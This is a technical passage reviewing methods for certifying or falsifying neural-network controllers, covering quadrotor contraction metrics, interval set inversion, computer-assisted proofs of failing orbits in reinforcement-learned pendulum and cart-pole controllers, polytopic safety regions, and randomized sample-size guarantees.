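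The pendulum controller did stay within a torque limit, although a generous one, at four times the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum. The derivation also sets c to zero for simplicity, which guarantees only that distances do not grow.

### How far the quadrotor's guarantee reaches

The certificate proves that nearby trajectories approach one another while they are in the region. It does not prove that they stay there, and it does not cover flight outside the region. In simulations with 100 random starting states, some trajectories left the region and came back, and the controller still brought them to the target path.

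To follow a planned flight with states x*(t) and commands u*(t), the quadrotor uses the command π(x) − π(x*) + u*, where π is the learned controller. It is guaranteed to converge to the planned flight if it starts within a tube around that flight and the tube fits inside the region. The tube's width depends on the metric and takes a lot of computation to find. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov give a simpler test. If a ball of radius R around the planned state always fits inside the region, convergence is guaranteed from every start within R/√50 of the planned one.

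For a quadrotor hovering at the centre of the region, the closest limits are on roll and pitch, at 22.5 degrees or 0.39 radians. The simple test therefore covers starts within 0.39/√50, or about 0.056, of the hovering state. A quadrotor displaced only in position must start within about 6 centimetres of its target, although the region is 20 metres wide. The published numbers prove no more than this, though the exact tube may be much larger and the simulations suggest that the controller works from most of the region.

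The guaranteed convergence is also slow. Distances in the learned metric shrink from the start, but the ordinary distance could first grow by a factor of up to √50, or about 7. At a rate of 0.1 per second, the bound on the ordinary distance takes about 20 seconds to fall to the initial distance.

The controller can also command any rotation rate or change of thrust, without limit. If a real motor can't deliver what is commanded, the certificate no longer covers the closed loop. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov name bounded commands and a proof that trajectories stay in the region as future work.

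### Adding uncertain parameters

The model has no uncertain parameters, so the study certifies no safety margin in the sense of the first section. A contracting loop still tolerates some modelling error. If the true rates of change differ from the model's by at most w, a trajectory that starts on the planned path stays within √50·w/0.1, or about 71w, of it, provided that everything remains inside the region. This bound keeps a hovering quadrotor within the roll and pitch limits only if w is below about 0.0055, which corresponds to a thrust error of about 0.05 per cent. The uncertainty in a real motor's thrust is far larger.

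A better margin would require including the parameter in the calculation. Suppose an unknown factor κ between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplies the thrust in the three acceleration equations. For the vehicle, one option was to treat such a parameter as a state with zero derivative. This doesn't work for contraction, because two quadrotors with different values of κ keep that difference forever, so the trajectories of the enlarged system can't all converge.

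Instead, the program has to take κ as an additional input when it computes bounds on G. κ then appears in eight entries of J and widens their intervals. G remains a ten-by-ten matrix, so the number of corners per box stays at 1,024. If the wider intervals still pass, the number of boxes also stays at 100.

If they don't pass, the parameter ranges need splitting too. Splitting each of k ranges into m pieces gives 100·mᵏ boxes. The table assumes ten pieces per range, the same number of training steps and the same time per box.

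| Uncertain parameters | Boxes | Corner checks of G per step | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 102,400 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1.6 hours |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 million | 16 hours |
| 3 | 100,000 | 102 million | 6.7 days |

One or two parameters therefore look feasible on a desktop computer, and more would be feasible if some of them needed no splitting. The parameters should be included in training from the start, because training stops as soon as the bounds pass and the finished networks may have little margin for uncertainty added later.

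Such a certificate would show that the loop contracts for every κ in the range, so its trajectories would converge to one another. They could still settle at some distance from the plan, because a flight planned for κ = 1 is not a trajectory of a quadrotor with κ = 0.95. Bounding that distance takes a further calculation like the one with w.

### Set inversion on a network trained without bounds

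Long before the quadrotor study, De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) applied interval branch-and-bound to trained networks in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*. They used it to find the input that maximizes a fixed network's output, which some reinforcement-learning methods need to do to choose the best action. They noted that such a network can't be rewritten so that each variable occurs less often. Taylor models gave tight bounds on small boxes, but the error term became very large on large ones. They therefore developed another polynomial method, whose bounds are never looser than those of plain interval arithmetic. The quadrotor study rewrites only the formula that combines its networks' outputs, not the networks themselves.

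Nasiotis (2023), in *Accelerating SIVIA (Set Inversion via Interval Analysis)*, measured how SIVIA, the branch-and-prune algorithm from the first section, performs on an ordinary network. The network, a classifier rather than a controller, takes six measurements of a patient's spine, passes them through 30 hidden neurons, and has two outputs, normal and abnormal. The aim is to find all inputs for which the output for a given class lies between 0.8 and 1.

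Nasiotis's GPU version first divides the whole input space into boxes of the minimum width and then tests them all in parallel, whereas standard SIVIA splits only undetermined boxes. The CPU in the table ran standard SIVIA, but the box counts are for the parallel version. They follow from the thesis's formula if each input spans a width of 2, an assumption consistent with the number of batches the thesis reports.

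| Minimum width | Boxes | One ordinary processor | Eight graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 billion | 29 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 0.06 | 69 billion | 15 hours | 10 seconds |
| 0.03 | 4.4 trillion | unfinished after 270 hours | 8 minutes |

Each row has twice as many pieces per axis as the one before, and so 2⁶ = 64 times as many boxes. Nasiotis reports speedups of up to 8,000 times over the ordinary processor. That allows only about two halvings of the box width in six dimensions, and little more than one in ten. The thesis concludes that large networks remain out of reach because the search is exhaustive, and that faster hardware must be combined with better mathematics.

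The thesis and the quadrotor study also have different goals. Nasiotis wanted to map the boundary of one class in an already trained network, so the algorithm had to follow that boundary with small boxes wherever it lay. The quadrotor study only had to show that every box passed. Training could keep changing the networks until no boundary between passing and failing states ran through the region, and the bounds were tight enough to prove this with 100 large boxes.

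## Proving that reinforcement-learned controllers fail

The quadrotor's training ended with a proof for every box. When a proof attempt fails, most verifiers of learned controllers can't determine whether the controller is at fault. For example, the reachability methods that *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes may fail only because their bounds are loose. Proving that a controller fails requires showing that an actual run fails.

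Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error so that it collects more reward. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) proves that some controllers trained this way never reach their goal from certain starting states, even though they score well on average.

### Two benchmarks with good average scores

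In the first benchmark, a motor has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum from a horizontal position against gravity. A run has 200 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the penalty at each step is mainly the square of the angle from upright. The simulator uses semi-implicit Euler, which updates the speed and then uses the new speed to update the angle, whereas explicit Euler updates both from the old values.

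In the second benchmark, a motor pushes a cart back and forth to swing up a pole attached to it.

For each benchmark, Cyranka and colleagues trained a deep network by reinforcement learning. They then fitted small networks and short formulas to its commands and tuned the formulas for higher reward. They also tested a pendulum formula published by Landajuela and colleagues. The table gives pendulum scores averaged over 100 runs, where zero is best.

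| Controller | Training simulator | Explicit Euler, same step |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |

The published formula appears to perform as well as the deep network on the training simulator, but their performance differs when the same pendulum is simulated with a different numerical method.

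### From a candidate to a proved orbit

Cyranka and colleagues look for bad runs with an evolutionary search over starting states. They then use Newton's method to adjust part of a bad run until its last state almost matches its first. If the match were exact, that part would repeat forever as a periodic orbit. Rounding errors prevent an exact match, so a separate test has to prove that a true orbit exists nearby.

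The plant x′ = u with the controller u = −x³ illustrates the test. Its state settles to zero from every starting value. An Euler simulation with a step of 1 replaces x by x − x³ at each step. If x² = 2, the result is −x, so the simulation alternates between √2 and −√2 forever.

Suppose a search has found only the rough candidate 1.4. Write the condition as G(x) = x² − 2 = 0, and let T(x) = x − 0.36·G(x). The factor 0.36 is roughly the inverse of G's slope at 1.4, which is 2.8. Any point that T leaves unchanged solves G(x) = 0. The test needs three numbers:

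- Y is the size of the first correction: 0.36 × |1.4² − 2| = 0.0144.
- Z₀ is the error in the approximate inverse: |1 − 0.36 × 2.8| = 0.008.
- Z₂ bounds the effect of the changing slope within a chosen distance of the candidate. For a distance of 0.1, it is 0.36 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.072.

Within that distance, T shrinks the gap between any two points to at most Z₀ + Z₂ = 0.08 times its original size. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that exactly one solution lies there, at a distance of at most Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) = 0.0157 from 1.4 (the true distance is 0.0142).

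For a real orbit, the unknowns are all the states along it. A 28-step pendulum orbit has 56 unknowns. G lists the mismatch between each state and the simulator's step from the previous one. Interval arithmetic bounds Y, Z₀ and Z₂, so rounding can't invalidate the proof. Torque limits and ReLU neurons have kinks, where the slope is undefined. The program stops with an error if a box touches a kink, so a completed calculation also proves that the box contains no kinks.

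The test checks all the steps together, which limits the wrapping effect. Bad runs that don't repeat require a forward simulation from a very thin interval, which widens as the run goes on. One such run of 1,000 steps needed 163 bits of precision, about three times what double precision provides.

Cyranka and colleagues keep the plant's parameters fixed, but the same test can prove a whole parameter box invalid. If an uncertain gain g between 0.95 and 1.05 multiplies the command in the small example, the condition becomes g·x² = 2, and the worst-case values over all gains are Y = 0.050, Z₀ = 0.058 and Z₂ = 0.076. The test still succeeds, so the simulation has an orbit for every gain in the box. The failing start differs with the gain, which the definition of an invalid box allows.

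The example also shows two limits of these proofs. First, its orbit exists only in the simulation, since the plant itself settles. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) warns that a discretised system can have attractors that the continuous one lacks. Second, the orbit is unstable, so trajectories that start slightly off it move away. Cyranka and colleagues found their orbits by simulation and infer from this that they are stable, but the test doesn't prove it. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) proves local attraction for an eight-step orbit of an 896-dimensional map built from a language model.

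### Failures of the pendulum controllers

Under the published formula, the pendulum can keep turning without ever stopping upright. Cyranka and colleagues proved that such orbits exist for both the explicit Euler and semi-implicit methods at steps of 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001 seconds, and for explicit Euler at 0.05 seconds. As the step shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds, the time for one turn rises from 1.66 to 1.84 seconds under explicit Euler and falls from 2.02 to 1.87 seconds under the semi-implicit method. The two times seem to approach a common value, so the differential equation probably has this orbit too. None of the proofs covers the training simulator, where 100 simulated runs all settled, so its coarse step may have hidden a real failure.

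The formula tuned by gradient has periodic orbits in the training simulator itself.

A simpler formula fails in a way that can be checked by hand. With θ for the angle from upright and ω for the angular speed, its command is

−(1.074·ω·cos θ + 3.064·sin θ)/0.482,

limited to between −2 and 2. At θ = 2.73 radians, or 156 degrees, the formula gives −2.54, which the limit cuts to −2. That torque exactly balances gravity at this angle. Small movements leave the command beyond the limit, so the torque stays constant. The model has no friction, so the pendulum swings around this angle forever. This happens from every start within 0.03 radians of 2.73 at speeds up to 0.1 radians per second, which makes that whole box of starting states invalid. The published proof covers one run from the edge of this trap, which stays away from upright for all of its 1,000 steps.

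Many of the other proved runs are less worrying. They start almost exactly at the hanging position, where the formulas command almost no torque, and reach upright after about ten seconds.

For the deep network, the search found no stable orbit and no especially long bad run. The network's worst 1,000-step run in the training simulator scored −426.

### Failures on the cart

In the cart-pole problem, one formula keeps the pole nearly upright while the cart speeds away. Cyranka and colleagues measure this with a penalty that includes the squared speeds. In their theorem, the penalty over 2,000 steps is at least 266,000 for explicit Euler and 377,000 for the semi-implicit method. Their appendix gives 26,674 and 37,746, so the theorem's figures appear to be too large by a factor of ten, but the cart runs away in either case.

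They also proved that periodic orbits exist for the deep network, which they believe was a first. They had to treat the step size as an unknown too, because an orbit of the differential equation rarely lasts a whole number of steps. The proofs therefore hold for steps of about 0.0098 seconds instead of exactly 0.01. These orbits are barely failures, since the pole wobbles by at most 3.5 degrees and the controller earns about 90 per cent of the maximum reward.

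Cyranka and colleagues couldn't prove a much worse run of the deep network, with a penalty near 396,000 at a step of 0.005. The intervals grew too wide to bound such runs in a network with layers of 400 and 300 neurons. They conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The average scores on these two benchmarks support this, but the smaller number of proved failures for large networks doesn't, because their failures are also harder to prove.

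### Safe and unsafe regions on piecewise affine plants

Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, compute both the starting states from which a controller succeeds and those from which it fails. Their plants are piecewise affine, meaning that the state space is divided into flat-sided regions called polytopes, and in each one the next state is a linear function of the current state and command plus a constant. ReLU networks and decision trees are also piecewise affine, so the closed loop is too.

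In a simple example, the plant's next state is 2x + u, the controller is u = −1.5x, the actuator is limited to ±1.5, and x must approach zero without leaving [−4, 4]. When x is above 1, the actuator is at its limit and the next state is 2x − 1.5. A simulation from x = 2 goes to 2.5, 3.5 and then 5.5, so it fails. Applying the formula three times gives 8x − 10.5, which proves that the failure extends from this one simulated start to every start between 1.82 and 2.12, all of which leave [−4, 4] at the third step.

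The algorithm does the same in more dimensions:

1. It picks a random state that has no verdict yet and simulates from there until the run enters a region already known to be safe or unsafe, or leaves the permitted range.
2. It records which affine piece the run passes through at each step.
3. It uses linear programming to expand the run into a sequence of polytopes, each inside a single piece, with the last one inside the known region.
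4. It adds these polytopes to the safe or unsafe region.

The verifier can prove either safety or failure because an affine function maps a polytope exactly onto another polytope. No overestimation builds up, so an unsafe verdict is as reliable as a safe one, unlike the rejections in the cruise-control search. With a nonlinear plant, the image has curved sides, and a verifier must enclose it in a larger set. It can still prove failure if the whole enclosure is unsafe, but loose bounds often prevent that.

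Under mild assumptions, the two regions eventually cover every state except those on boundaries and those that neither reach the goal nor leave the range. In the small example, x = 1.5 does neither because it never moves.

The test case is a pendulum near upright that can bounce off a wall. For some networks, a thin unsafe strip cuts through a large safe region, so a small error in the state there would turn success into failure. Another region remains undecided because the pendulum hits the wall repeatedly there. Sadraddini and colleagues show the regions in figures but don't report their areas.

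The networks had at most four layers of two neurons and performed poorly. They learned by imitating a conventional controller because reinforcement learning didn't work at that size. In larger networks the affine pieces can be very small, so the algorithm needs many more polytopes. The method also assumes that the plant is known exactly, so it doesn't certify a margin for parameter uncertainty.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) also enumerates regions of counterexamples, for a neural network that drives a car. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network, so the study cut its second network to two layers of 16 neurons.

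### Searching for the smallest harmful change

Researchers can use simulation to look for failures in systems too complicated for either kind of proof. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) search for the smallest parameter change that makes a controller violate its requirement. They write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language that assigns each run a number, positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 gets 0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 gets −0.2.

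The search has two layers. The outer layer proposes parameter values, and for each proposal the inner layer looks for the worst run among 100 simulations. The outer layer then makes new proposals, favouring values that cause a violation and lie close to the nominal ones. An optional heuristic also compares each worst run with the worst run at the nominal parameters, because a large difference suggests that a violation is near.

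The table gives the number of violating proposals out of 300 (three searches of 100) and the normalised distance of the closest one. For scale, reducing the CarRun car's turning response by 17 per cent and its speed response by 18 per cent is a distance of 0.19.

| System | Parameters that can vary | Violations | Closest | Violations, with heuristic | Closest, with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
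| Cart-pole | two masses, pole length, force | 69 | 0.285 | 79 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | wind, turbulence, gravity | 74 | 0.026 | 84 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle (circular track) | force, speed and steering response | 22 | 0.102 | 57 | 0.068 |
| CarRun (straight track) | speed and steering response | 68 | 0.161 | 109 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | mass, acceleration limits of the car ahead | 43 | 0.110 | 110 | 0.138 |
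| Water tank | inflow and outflow rates | 54 | 0.296 | 45 | 0.319 |

The search found violations in all six systems. Between 7 and 25 per cent of its proposals succeeded, or 15 to 37 per cent with the heuristic. These rates don't measure how often the controllers fail, because the search deliberately samples near the boundary between passing and failing. With the same limit of 10,000 simulations per search, a conventional one-layer tool found no violation for the lunar lander.

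An earlier version, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), compared learned controllers with classical ones. In adaptive cruise control, the closest violation found was at 0.11 for the learned controller and 0.64 for the classical one. In the water tank, the order was reversed, with the learned controller at 0.30 and the classical one at 0.06. In a fuel-control system, 600 proposals per controller produced no violation. This unsuccessful search doesn't prove Zhang and colleagues' claim that the system is always robust in the tested range.

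If a validated simulation confirmed the closest lunar-lander violation, the safety margin would be at most 0.020 in normalised units. This figure is a Euclidean distance, which is never smaller than the largest single deviation, so the bound also holds for the box-shaped margin from the first section.

One violation doesn't make a whole box invalid, because nearby parameter values may still pass. In their 2023 maps, Zhang and colleagues saw abrupt changes and local fluctuations for learned controllers, whereas classical ones often declined smoothly. One failing value is therefore weak evidence that its neighbours fail. The violation can still be useful for retraining, as counterexamples were for the pendulum with the uncertain gain.

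### What runs without failure guarantee

Random sampling gives a guarantee of a different kind. Suppose the parameters and starting states come from a known probability distribution, and the true failure probability is greater than e. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is then less than (1 − e)ᴺ. If N is large enough to make this at most d, N successes show with confidence 1 − d that the failure probability is at most e. The condition is

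N ≥ ln(1/d) / ln(1/(1 − e)).

For e = 0.01 and d = 0.001, this gives 688 runs. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 688 runs are enough for one parameter or a hundred. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) derived explicit sample sizes for control systems. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) extended such results to cases where a few runs may fail.

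*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) applies this approach to a learned controller. Using 150,000 closed-loop runs, it bounds the failure probability at 1 in 10,000 with 99.9999 per cent confidence.

Such a test can miss rare failures. The pendulum formula that gets stuck at 156 degrees has two traps, one on each side. Together they cover about 0.6 per cent of the starting states if the angle is uniformly random and the speed is uniform up to 1 radian per second in either direction. A test of 100 runs would miss both traps more than half the time. A test of 688 runs would miss both about 1.6 per cent of the time, but the guarantee would still be correct in those cases because 0.6 per cent is below the permitted 1 per cent.

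The guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose an engineer draws a car's mass uniformly between 900 and 1,300 kilograms, and the controller fails only above 1,297. The failure probability is then 0.75 per cent, but a car that weighs 1,299 kilograms fails every time. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, use two worst-case criteria to argue for the uniform distribution when the true one is unknown. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but a low failure probability still doesn't show that the controller is safe for a particular car.

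*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a rocket-landing network gives safe commands. The inputs for which safety remains undetermined have a total probability of at most the gap between these bounds. The calculation covers only the network's commands, not the rocket's resulting flight.
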